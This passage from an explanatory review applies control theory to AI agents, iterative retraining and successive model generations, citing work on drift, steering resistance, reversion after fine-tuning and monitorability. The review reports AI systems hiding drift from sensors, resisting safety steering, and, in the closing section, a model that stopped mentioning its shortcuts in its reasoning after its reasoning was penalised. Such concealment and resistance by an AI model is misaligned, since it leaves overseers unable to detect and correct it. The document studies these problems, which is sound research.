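So even the direction of the effect is unknown. A language model did the extra scoring, which narrowed the ranges by settling answers that did not match the prepared lists. The model had already seen the overall results, so its judgements were not independent. Better scoring of the remaining answers would not resolve the abstentions.

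Itkin then counted abstention as a separate outcome, neither right nor wrong. On TruthfulQA, agents abstained 1.2 percentage points less often with late verification. Fluctuation in the share of answers labelled wrong rose by 0.003 on PsiloQA and 0.002 on TruthfulQA. Both 95% intervals included zero and stayed below 0.014. A large increase in this fluctuation is therefore unlikely in this setup, but Itkin chose the analysis after seeing earlier results and doesn't claim that delay has no effect.

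Even a clear result would not have tested the ceiling, because nobody knows the gain of a written comment, meaning how far it moves an agent for each unit of error. Itkin could choose the number of rounds of delay, but did not measure the gain of a verifier's notes. Without that measurement, an engineer can't tell whether a debate is above or below the ceiling.

### Loops that settle, cycle or wander

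Some researchers avoid the problem of measuring gain by tracking how a loop's output changes. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) gave the 8-billion-parameter model deepseek-r1:8b a sentence about music connecting people and fed its output back to it 50 times. Under one prompt, the model had to make the text more fluent while keeping its meaning; under another, it had to summarize the text and then negate its main idea.

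Tacheny converted each sentence into a vector and scored similarity on a scale calibrated against human judgements. With the rewriting prompt, successive sentences scored between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. With the negation prompt, successive sentences mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2. Tacheny also searched for clusters, which are stretches of the run in which the meaning stayed similar. The rewriting prompt produced between one and five, depending on how tight a cluster had to be, and the negation prompt produced none. Tacheny calls the rewriting loop contractive and the negation loop exploratory, and concludes that the prompt, rather than the model, controls the behaviour.

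The experiment shows that a prompt can make a large difference, but it used only one model, so it can't rule out that the model matters too. It also used only one run per prompt, from a single starting sentence. In control theory, a loop contracts if runs from different starting points come together, so observing contraction would take at least two runs per prompt.

The search for clusters also can't detect a loop that alternates between two meanings, because it looks for stretches in which each sentence resembles the one before. In an alternating loop, each sentence resembles the one two steps before. The wording of the "contractive" run itself alternates. From step 3 to step 12, every odd-numbered sentence is about music's power to bridge cultural divides, and every even-numbered one is about its ability to transcend cultural boundaries.

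In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same two-step cycle in eight models that paraphrased English sentences 15 times. They compared each text with the one two steps earlier, letter by letter, on a scale where 1 means identical. Llama-3-70B averaged 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. The cycle persisted when they switched at random between four prompts, and when they alternated between four models. The presence of the cycle in every model supports Tacheny's view that the task matters greatly. But the cycle's strength varied between models, and the larger of two Llama models had the weaker cycle.

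Whether such a loop counts as settled depends on whether one measures meaning or wording. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of agents and tracked four properties. The chains pulled texts more strongly towards particular levels of toxicity than towards particular lengths. Calling a chain "stable" can therefore obscure differences between its properties.

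### Does stability belong to the harness?

If prompts and delays matter so much, perhaps a developer could measure the stability of the software around a model once and keep the result when the model changes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. This software, called the harness, selects the model's input, runs its tools, checks its output and determines when to retry. They treat the harness as the controller and the model as a component without memory or feedback of its own. They argue that a better model may cause fewer problems, but the response to a problem "does not improve when the model is upgraded".

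By their own definitions, two of the three quantities they attribute to the harness alone also depend on the model. Control lag, the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and a correction reaching the model, does depend mainly on the harness. Context drift is how far the text in the model's context moves from where it started, and the model writes some of that text. An agent is stable if its expected distance from the goal never increases from one step to the next. Each step includes an action by the model, so the expected distance depends on which actions the model tends to take.

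The experiment tested three models with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, and measured how many tasks the agents solved, averaged over two runs. The improved harness summarized old steps and retried failed tool calls. The full harness also checked each step, looked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
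|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing a model's harness moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model under one harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. This is good evidence that the harness matters, but the experiment didn't test what happens after an upgrade. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose models of similar ability and harnesses that differed widely, so they could expect the harness to account for most of the variation. They did not measure stability, drift or lag in this experiment, and they have not run the small-disturbance test they describe.

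The differences between models were largest under the full harness. Its checking and recovery features added 9 points for GLM-5.1 but only 1.5 for Kimi K2.6, and the gap was similar in both runs. GLM-5.1 may have made more mistakes that the harness could catch, or it may have used the warnings better.

Itkin's numerical experiment is closer to a direct test, because all six models received the same instruction, gain and lag. At lag five, Mistral-Nemo overshot in 14 of its 24 runs and every other model overshot in at least 23, so the loop's behaviour depended partly on the model. Changing the lag had a larger effect than changing the model, which supports the weaker claim that the harness often matters more than the model.

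An agent's responsiveness affects the loop's gain, just as the heat pump's did. Suppose an agent moves only a share w of the way from its current estimate to the suggested one. If the harness uses a gain of 0.5, the loop's actual gain is 0.5·w. At lag five, the loop is stable if w is below about 0.57 and unstable above it. A new model that follows instructions more closely could therefore destabilize a group even if the harness stayed the same. Itkin's data show that models differ in how closely they follow the suggestions, but not why Mistral-Nemo overshot less often. The June version suggested that agents with independent judgement would make real systems more stable than the theory predicts, but the September version omits this claim.

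Some properties do belong to the harness, such as whether a loop is certain to end. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searched 6,549 agent projects for loops that could run forever and found failures in 47. In one project, the code keeps asking a model for a plan until it receives one it can read, with no limit on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of being unreadable, the code needs about 1.1 attempts on average, but if a particular request always leads to an unreadable plan, the loop never ends. A better model might make this rarer, but only a limit in the code can rule it out. Like the limits on the thermostat's set point, a cap of five attempts works with any model, but it guarantees only that the loop will end, perhaps without a plan.

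## Can feedback keep successive generations of models on target?

A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed while its harness corrects its mistakes. But when one model helps train the next, its errors can carry over into its successor, which then helps train another. Beren Millidge argued in a 2025 essay on recursive self-improvement that developers should treat the whole series as a feedback loop and correct it at every step.

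### Steering instead of aiming

Millidge compares the problem to a flight to Mars. Engineers who could choose only the launch angle would miss, because turbulence and uneven thrust alter the course slightly, and the error grows to millions of kilometres over the journey. Real spacecraft arrive because they measure their course and correct it. Millidge thinks much of the theory about self-improving AI leaves out such corrections and assumes that developers must give the first model exactly the right values, then hope those values survive every later round of self-improvement. He agrees that this would almost certainly fail, since nobody can predict how each round will disturb a model's values.

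Feedback makes the starting point matter less. If two rooms start 4 and 8 degrees too cold, thermostats with a gain of 0.5 bring them within a quarter of a degree of each other after four checks. Feedback also tolerates modelling errors, as the thermostat did with heat pumps of different strengths. A controller can also be far simpler than the system it controls. A thermostat, for example, doesn't have to simulate the air in the room. Millidge therefore thinks fairly simple systems might regulate much more capable ones, if the first model starts out reasonably close to the target.

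The feedback loop needs a defined target, short delays, and sensors that detect many independent kinds of drift faster than the model changes. Millidge is optimistic about the sensors because developers can read a model's weights, activations and code, though understanding them will probably take large advances in interpretability. The actuators, which correct the model, can be imprecise, but more correction must always push the model further in the intended direction.

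Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, suggests a pause similar to the one Millidge proposes after each round. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he suggests that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it in their own AI research. Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are limited because research continues with the previous model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days wholly inadequate.

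These estimates measure how much a wait slows progress. For feedback to work, the wait must also be long enough for checks and repairs to finish before the new model starts to influence its successor. A 14-day wait is long enough if they take ten days, but not if they take two months. Competition may also make waiting difficult. A critic in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* called a pause "literally impossible" because rival developers would not slow down.

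### Unknown dynamics and an undefined target

One reader of Millidge's essay objected that nobody knows the laws of self-improvement the way spacecraft navigators know the laws of motion. But Millidge had already argued in the essay that designing a controller takes only rough knowledge of the system's dynamics. Near an equilibrium, a linear approximation is often good enough. The controller then keeps the system near the equilibrium, where the approximation remains good.

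That reasoning requires a limit on how far one step can move the system. Nobody has such a limit for a round of self-improvement, which might introduce a new training method or architecture. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) lists criteria for the convergence of recursive self-modification among the field's open problems. To prove stability, developers need some limits on the dynamics, though not an exact model of them.

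Another reader objected that alignment has no measurable set point, and that developers who had one could train the model towards it without control theory. The second claim goes too far, because gradient descent is a feedback loop and can become unstable if its steps are too large. But the lack of a set point is a serious problem, as Millidge acknowledges.

A third reader thought Millidge had misunderstood the pessimists. According to this reader, they mainly fear that the first model already has the wrong goals and cooperates only while it is weak. If so, a feedback loop that kept each model close to its predecessor would preserve those goals.

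In *Out of Control*, Elija Perrier argues more broadly for using control theory in alignment. Many safety results describe a single model, which makes them hard to compare or generalize. Researchers also rarely study how safeguards affect one another, though a badly designed data pipeline could undermine a good safety filter. Perrier proposes a stack of ten layers, from hardware to society. For each safeguard, researchers would state what it measures, what it changes, and what the layers above can rely on.

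Perrier answers the objection that modern AI is too complex for this approach by pointing out that engineers developed stochastic and robust control for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can provide safety bounds. Both points are true, but a correct bound can still be too loose to be useful, as the transformer with a Lipschitz bound of 10^264 shows.

A small example in the paper links two of the layers. Training changes a model's weights w, and a single safety score y measures the result:

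w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

Here u is the training update, and c is a known list of numbers that converts the weights into a score. One algorithm estimates the weights from the scores, and another uses the estimate to choose the update. Perrier presents the combination as provably optimal.

The example assumes that developers know both c and the target score, which are the hardest things to obtain in practice. The proof also fails when there is more than one weight. Suppose the score is the sum of two weights. If noise raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the score stays the same, so the controller can't detect the change. Such changes accumulate, so the uncertainty about the weights grows without limit and the example's steady-state estimator doesn't exist. A real model has billions of weights, so developers would need many independent measurements, as Millidge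 recommends.

### Misleading sensors and sudden jumps

Even a good measurement can become misleading once developers optimize a model against it. Suppose each round of retraining lowers a drift reading by 1, half by reducing the drift and half by hiding it from the sensor. If the reading starts at an accurate 4, it falls to 0 after four rounds, but the true drift is still 2. The loop then stops making corrections because the reading has reached its set point. Sensors may also lose accuracy as models become more capable, which would make this worse.

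Perrier replies that this problem affects every method that optimizes a measure, and that control theory has tools for it, such as designing for the worst behaviour in a specified set. But a more capable model may find a strategy outside that set. Millidge would start with a model aligned enough not to work against its controller. This would help against deliberate deception, but less against hidden drift, which ordinary training can reward even if the model does not intend to hide anything.

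Readers also objected that control theory usually deals with smooth changes, whereas self-improvement happens in steps. The thermostat acts only once every ten minutes, so steps alone are not a problem, but large ones can be. If a loop can recover from a drift of up to 10 and the drift is now 5, an update that adds 6 puts the system beyond recovery, even if every earlier update added only 1.

### A retraining loop with a proof

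*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) proves that repeated retraining settles under certain conditions for some simpler models whose predictions change the data that later versions learn from. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the new defaults.

Suppose 10% of borrowers would default if the bank predicted no risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate. If the bank always retrains to match the latest rate, then

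next prediction = 10% + 0.5 × current prediction.

A predicted default risk of 10% rises to 15%, then 17.5%, and settles at 20%. If each point of predicted risk instead added 1.2 points to the default rate, the predictions would climb to 100%.

The general theorem uses three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can change when the model's parameters change. The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards in any direction, and the smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so it converges to a single stable model if

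ε < γ/β.

For the bank, which uses squared error, γ and β are equal and the limit on sensitivity is 1.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may not converge if any of the three conditions is unmet. In one example, the loss is smooth and convex but not strongly convex, and the model alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however little it affects the data. The theorem also requires that deploying the same model at two different times produce the same data. People who have learned to work with earlier models may respond differently the second time.

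Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* that deep networks violate strong convexity. One reason is that many different sets of weights give the same predictions, so the loss can't have a single lowest point. They proved a version of the convergence result that requires strong convexity only in the predictions, which squared error satisfies. For ordinary neural networks, this version guarantees convergence to a small region around a stable model.

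In exchange, Mofakhami and colleagues need a stricter limit on how much the data change when the model changes. They measure this change with the χ² divergence, which is infinite if one model leads to data that another never would. Such a limit may be reasonable for a bank's customers, but it is much less plausible for a series of increasingly capable models, because a new model may write programs or proofs that its predecessors almost never produced.

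Retraining can also fail to settle when the response to predictions changes suddenly at a threshold. Suppose a school gives extra help when its model predicts less than an even chance of graduating, and students graduate only with that help. If the model predicts a low chance for all the students, they all get help and graduate, so the retrained model predicts a high chance. The next students get no help and don't graduate, so after retraining the model predicts a low chance again.

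*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that avoids this however the data respond. In the school's case, each new model trains on all past data instead of just the latest, and the predictions approach one half. The school then uses a random mix of all the models so far. The mix is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would have done much better on the data the mix produced. The approximation improves with more rounds.

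To get this guarantee for successive AI systems, a developer would have to keep using the old models alongside the new one. The theorem covers the models' average performance but not the latest model's. Farina and Perdomo's results for standard training methods still require convex losses or similar conditions, which the loss of a deep network generally doesn't satisfy.

Stability can also be undesirable. When the bank makes its stable prediction of 20%, a fifth of borrowers default and the average squared error is 0.16. If the bank had predicted no risk at all, only 10% would have defaulted and the error would have been 0.10. Retraining doesn't lead the bank to this better prediction, because it only fits the data that the current model produces. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the only stable model, even though that model has the highest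 error of all those available on the data it brings about.

### Real data as an anchor

Generative models are a closer comparison, because one model's output can become training data for the next. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves that this loop can be stable if each round includes enough real data. In the ideal case, where the model can represent the real data perfectly, that means fewer than one generated example for every two real ones. The proof also requires the first model to be close to the best one, but doesn't specify how close. Loops that exceed the limit on generated data may also be stable.

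Their experiments with image generators support the general idea. Every model they retrained only on its own output got steadily worse. When they kept all the real images and added generated ones, a model that generates small photographs remained stable even with as many generated images as real ones. A model that generates faces remained stable only with fewer than half as many generated images as real ones. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) proves a similar result for two models that learn from shared data.

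Real data can serve as a set point here because the goal is to reproduce it, but human examples are a weaker guide for a model meant to do things no human has done.

Selecting good outputs doesn't remove every problem either. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) studied a loop in which a model's owner and its users both choose which outputs are used in later training. They proved that, within a standard model of preferences, no selection method can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both sides equal influence and remove dependence on the starting point. Feedback of this kind may therefore have to sacrifice diversity or equal influence to achieve the insensitivity to the starting point that Millidge expects.

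### When drift stops settling

Bertrand and colleagues' bound adds a new error in each round and shrinks the old ones by a constant factor. The same idea gives a simple model of drift across generations. Let d(k) be how far generation k is from the target. Each generation keeps a share r of the previous drift and adds one new unit:

d(k+1) = r·d(k) + 1.

If r is 0.8, drift settles at 5, where the loop removes one unit per generation and adds one. If a more capable model amplifies its predecessor's errors more strongly and r rises to 1.05, drift goes from 5 to 6.25, then 7.56 and 8.94. It keeps growing, reaching almost 21 after ten generations.

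r can rise above 1 even if the correction process stays the same. Suppose retraining always removes half of the inherited drift. If a model amplifies that drift by a factor of 1.6 before the correction, r is 0.8, and if the factor is 2.1, r is 1.05. This is the strongest form of another reader's objection to Millidge, that capability thresholds could make past trends misleading. A developer might see a drift of exactly 5 in every generation for years and have no warning of the change.

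If r rises gradually, measured drift does give some warning, but it lags behind the danger.

| Generation | r | Measured drift | Where drift would settle if r stopped changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 5.00 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 5.25 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 5.73 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 6.44 | 20 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 7.44 | It would grow forever |
| 5 | 1.05 | 8.81 | It would grow forever |

By generation 3, drift has risen by less than a third, but it is already on course to reach four times its original level. A developer who tracked r would see the problem sooner.

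However, a developer cannot work out r from a steady drift of 5 alone. An r of 0.8 with one new unit of drift per generation produces this level, but so does an r of 0.5 with 2.5 new units. To tell these cases apart, the developer could add one unit of drift to a test copy and train a successor from it. The successor's drift would be 5.8 if r is 0.8 and 5.5 if r is 0.5. This test would still measure r only for the present generation.

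Language models drift when they train on their own data. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that safety declined in every model after self-training, and that the damage accumulated as training continued. But an early rise in drift doesn't show whether the drift will settle. Starting from zero, the recursion gives drifts of 1, 1.8 and 2.44 when r is 0.8, and 1, 2.05 and 3.15 when r is 1.05. Noisy measurements would make these two sequences hard to tell apart.

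### A drift index in practice

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to detect drift during repeated self-improvement and stop the process before it went too far. Their goal drift index compares a model's answers with its original ones:

index = 0.38·meaning + 0.29·distribution + 0.21·structure + 0.12·vocabulary.

The meaning score is the distance between the vectors of the old and new answers. The distribution score compares the vectors of a group of recent answers with those of a baseline group. The structure score covers features such as length, lists and code blocks, and the vocabulary score covers word frequencies. The researchers fitted the weights to human judgements of drift on a small calibration set and used an alarm threshold of 0.44.

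This threshold allows large changes. Two answers with unrelated vectors have a meaning score of 0.5, and two with no words in common have a vocabulary score of 1. If two answers differ in both ways but share the same layout, the differences add only 0.31 to the index. Such a change would set off the alarm only if the distribution score were also fairly high.

The main experiment used three types of task, with 63 tasks of each type and up to 20 rounds of improvement per task. The researchers also checked each answer against explicit constraints, such as that code must be valid or that facts must not be invented.

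| Type of task | Quality score, start → end | Average drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.672 → 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.678 → 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.689 → 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |

Truthfulness improved least and accounted for all the violations, more than half of which were fabrications. On average, the drift index rose at first and levelled off after three to five rounds, as the recursion does when r is below 1.

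But the index measures any change, good or bad, so it rises when a model corrects a wrong answer and stays low when a model repeats a bad original one. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors may miss a problem that was present at the start. They also didn't run the same tasks without their safeguards, so the results can't show that the safeguards kept drift low.

Some of the figures conflict. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. It also counts 3,780 rounds in total, or 20 per task, although tasks were supposed to stop once they converged, which took eight or nine rounds on average.

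The experiment is also far from real successor training. Sahoo and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and never changed its weights. Each "improved model" was the same model with a new prompt, which used a score comparing its previous answer with a reference solution. The loop is therefore closer to self-correction with a known target than to one model training another. The researchers expect new kinds of tasks and different architectures to require recalibration, and warn that human oversight may stop working for very capable or deceptive systems.

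## How does rising capability change the parts of a feedback loop?

In the drift recursion, a more capable model changes only the number r, but a real successor may change the equation too. If a household replaces its heat pump with one twice as strong, an engineer can double the gain and reuse the old analysis. But if the new heat pump has its own thermostat, set to a different temperature, the old equation no longer describes the house, because two controllers are adjusting the temperature of the same room.

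Suppose the household's thermostat aims for 20 degrees with gain *a*, and the built-in one aims for 24 degrees with gain *b*. The room's temperature x follows

x(t+1) = x(t) + a·(20 − x(t)) + b·(24 − x(t)).

If the gains are equal and small enough, the room settles at 22 degrees, which is neither thermostat's target. The gains also add. Two thermostats with gains of 1.1 would each be stable alone, but their combined gain of 2.2 makes the temperature swing further at every check.

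### Steering a model that corrects itself

At least one language model behaves a little like the new heat pump. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tried to push five models off topic. They asked each model to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, and added a vector for an unrelated subject to its activations at every token. The vectors came from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into separate features, each ideally representing one concept. For each feature, the researchers looked for the strength at which first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. A second language model scored the answers and checked them for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right".

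In one trial, Llama-3.3-70B was steered towards the subject of body positions. It began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to Snell's law, an optics law.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 trials. The last attempt was better than the first in about half of those, or 3.8% of all trials. The other four models, which have between 2 and 27 billion parameters, restarted in at most 1.2% of trials and improved their answers in under 1%. With an added prompt sentence telling the model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of trials and improved its answer in 14.8%.

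The table compares these results with several controls.

| Test of Llama-3.3-70B | Responses with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | – |
| Steering | 7.4% | about half |
| Steering, with the added instruction | 31.7% | about half |
| Steering, with 26 features switched off | 5.5% | about half |
| No steering, but the answer begins with off-topic text | 7.0–13.5% | about 95% |
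| Steering, on the questions that supplied the off-topic text | 2–3% | about half |

The five models never restarted an answer in 7,892 trials without steering, so they do not simply restart by default. When the researchers instead inserted off-topic text at the start of the answer, with steering off, the model restarted more often than under steering and almost always succeeded. Off-topic text in the answer is therefore enough to trigger a restart, even if the model cannot detect the steering itself, and continued steering makes recovery harder.

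It is less clear how the model stays on topic afterwards. While the steering continued, the text after a natural restart scored 54.5 for relevance. When the researchers instead supplied an on-topic passage of the same length, the steered model's continuation scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 without the passage. Recent on-topic text therefore explains about half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5. The rest may come from the particular wording of the correction, or from something inside the model that counteracts the steering.

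Some evidence suggests that the 26 internal features contribute to successful restarts. Switching them off reduced these restarts from 3.8% to 2.8% of trials, while switching off random features with similar activity did not reduce them. However, roughly half of the 26 were more active when the text was on topic, so they are not simply detectors of off-topic text.

In control terms, this plant has gained its own controller. The controller's main sensor is the text already written, and its set point is the user's question. The controller is weak, since over 96% of trials ended without a successful restart, but one sentence in the prompt made it act four times as often.

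Such a controller undermines the assumption that an actuator pushes by a known amount in a known direction. The same steering vector can take over an answer at first and have much less effect after the model restarts the answer. Weak steering did little, strong steering made the text repetitive or incoherent, and successful restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated strength.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that this resistance could block a developer's safety steering as well as an attack, because a model can't distinguish hostile steering from helpful steering, but they did not test safety steering. In Skifstad and colleagues' tests, steering reduced toxic text in models with up to 32 billion parameters, perhaps because a less toxic answer is still on topic.

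Five models from two families are too few to establish a threshold, although the change looks abrupt because only one model was above 1%. McKenzie and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the effects of scale, architecture and training. Their measure also doesn't count cases where a model drifts back to the topic without saying so, which could make a gradual change look sudden. They steered Llama-3.3-70B about 41% of the way through its layers, compared with 48% to 62% for the others, because that layer gave clearer results. They suspect that steering at an earlier layer leaves more layers in which to correct it, so the choice of layer may explain part of the gap. The added instruction had larger effects in larger models, which suggests a more gradual change.

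A higher restart rate doesn't always mean better control. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. A developer who tracked only the restart rate would have concluded that the model was getting better at correcting itself.

### A pull towards earlier behaviour

Steering affects a model only while it is being applied. To make a lasting correction, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

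They call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the softer spring stretches more. Each spring represents a dataset, and a larger dataset means a stiffer spring. Developers use far less data to make a model safe than to pretrain it, so later training should disturb the safe behaviour far more than the pretrained behaviour.

Ji and colleagues support this with a theorem about data compression, which applies to language models because a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. If the pretraining data are k times as large as the safety data, adding a little new data changes the model's fit to the safety data roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. But the theorem describes a model that fits all the data at once, whereas developers train on the datasets one after another. It also assumes that each dataset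 follows a particular statistical distribution. The experiments are therefore the main evidence for elasticity.

In one experiment, three snapshots of a model were saved during fine-tuning, and each was trained to imitate the others. Across three Llama models and three datasets, training a later snapshot to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). This is weak evidence that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it to a later one, because earlier snapshots might write more predictable text.

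In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Safety fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The models that had seen more safe examples started out safer but ended up less safe. The same thing happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

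A simple spring can't explain why the order reversed, because if two errors shrink by the same factor at every step, the larger one stays larger. For the order to reverse, two models must at some point have about the same safety score but change differently afterward. The score therefore doesn't describe the model's full state, just as the latest reading didn't describe the full state of the delayed thermostat. A developer who knows only a model's current safety score cannot predict how quickly further training will make it unsafe.

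Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters to test the effect of size. Performance dropped faster at first and more slowly later in the larger models. They saw the same pattern in copies of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. They interpret both results as a stronger pull towards pretrained behaviour. Another possible explanation is that larger models learn faster from any new data. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by training the models on behaviour that is new to them and checking whether the larger ones change just as quickly.

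For a house, the equivalent of this pull is cold weather. Suppose it is 0 degrees outside, the thermostat aims for 20 degrees with a gain of 0.5, and the house loses a share ℓ of its temperature between checks:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5·(20 − x(t)) − ℓ·x(t).

| Share lost between checks (ℓ) | Temperature where the room settles | Gap multiplied at each check by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 degrees | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 16.7 degrees | 0.4 |
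| 0.3 | 12.5 degrees | 0.2 |

A stronger pull makes the room settle faster, but further from the target. A developer who measured only how fast it settles would think the loop had improved.

Here, contrary to assumption, the loop's equilibrium does not stay at the target when the plant changes. The evidence suggests that the change is gradual as model size increases, but it covers only three sizes, all small by current standards, and Ji and colleagues leave a quantitative analysis to future work. The effect of the fine-tuning data is much less even, because the first few hundred unsafe examples cause most of the damage.

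The choice of examples may matter as much as their number. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that reversion comes mainly from examples that differ greatly from the safe model's predictions. If so, a developer can't judge the size of the disturbance by counting examples.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's own mistakes can also change its behaviour later in the same task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning. They gave a model a dictionary that mapped common words to numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

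If a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. This implies an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per step, so the model must have become less accurate on later steps.

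To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a long context alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models were less affected by length, but not by past errors. The abstract says only that greater size does not reduce the effect of past errors, while the caption to the results says that greater size increases it.

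These errors break the assumption that disturbances are independent of the loop's own error. As a simple model, suppose the chance of a mistake at each step is

b + k·f,

where b is the error rate with a perfect history, f is the share of earlier steps that were wrong, and k is the model's sensitivity to them. In the long run, f settles at b/(1 − k), if that is below 1. With b at 1%, the model gets 2% of steps wrong when k is 0.5 and 10% when k is 0.9. When k reaches 0.99, it eventually gets everything wrong. A small increase in k can therefore matter little at first and a great deal later.

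A larger model could even do worse overall. If greater size halved b to 0.5% but raised k from 0.5 to 0.95, the long-run error rate would rise from 2% to 10%. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, however, larger models stayed more accurate than smaller ones, and the gap grew as the task went on.

Their main measure, however, can't detect a change in k. It is the number of steps a model can complete before its chance of having made no mistakes falls below half. Until the first mistake, the history contains no errors for the model to react to. This number can therefore rise as models get larger even if they get worse at recovering, which seriously limits its use for judging agents that have to continue after a mistake.

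Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering, called thinking models, were not affected by earlier mistakes, so k in the simple model fell to about zero. Someone who had measured k only in models without this training, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, would have expected it to stay the same or rise in the next generation. The evidence suggests that k changes fairly gradually with size but abruptly with a new kind of training.

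A model's past mistakes can also lead it either to correct itself or to make more mistakes. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, off-topic text sometimes prompted Llama-3.3-70B to correct itself. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, wrong totals led to more wrong totals. The tasks were very different, and off-topic text is easier to recognise as a mistake than a wrong total. But if a new model notices and corrects mistakes that its predecessor copied, the feedback changes from amplifying errors to reducing them. An engineer who knew only the strength of the old feedback would wrongly expect errors to grow.

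### Sensors that become less accurate

Written reasoning makes some models more reliable and gives developers something to check. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a typical arrangement in which one advanced AI agent reviews another's actions and reasoning. The reviewing agent is a sensor, and how well it works depends partly on the other system's monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

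Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. A sensor calibrated on one model may therefore be less accurate on its successor. Because the properties are weakening at different speeds, monitorability seems to be declining gradually, though any one property could still fail abruptly.

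Training can damage a sensor directly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task properly. References to shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

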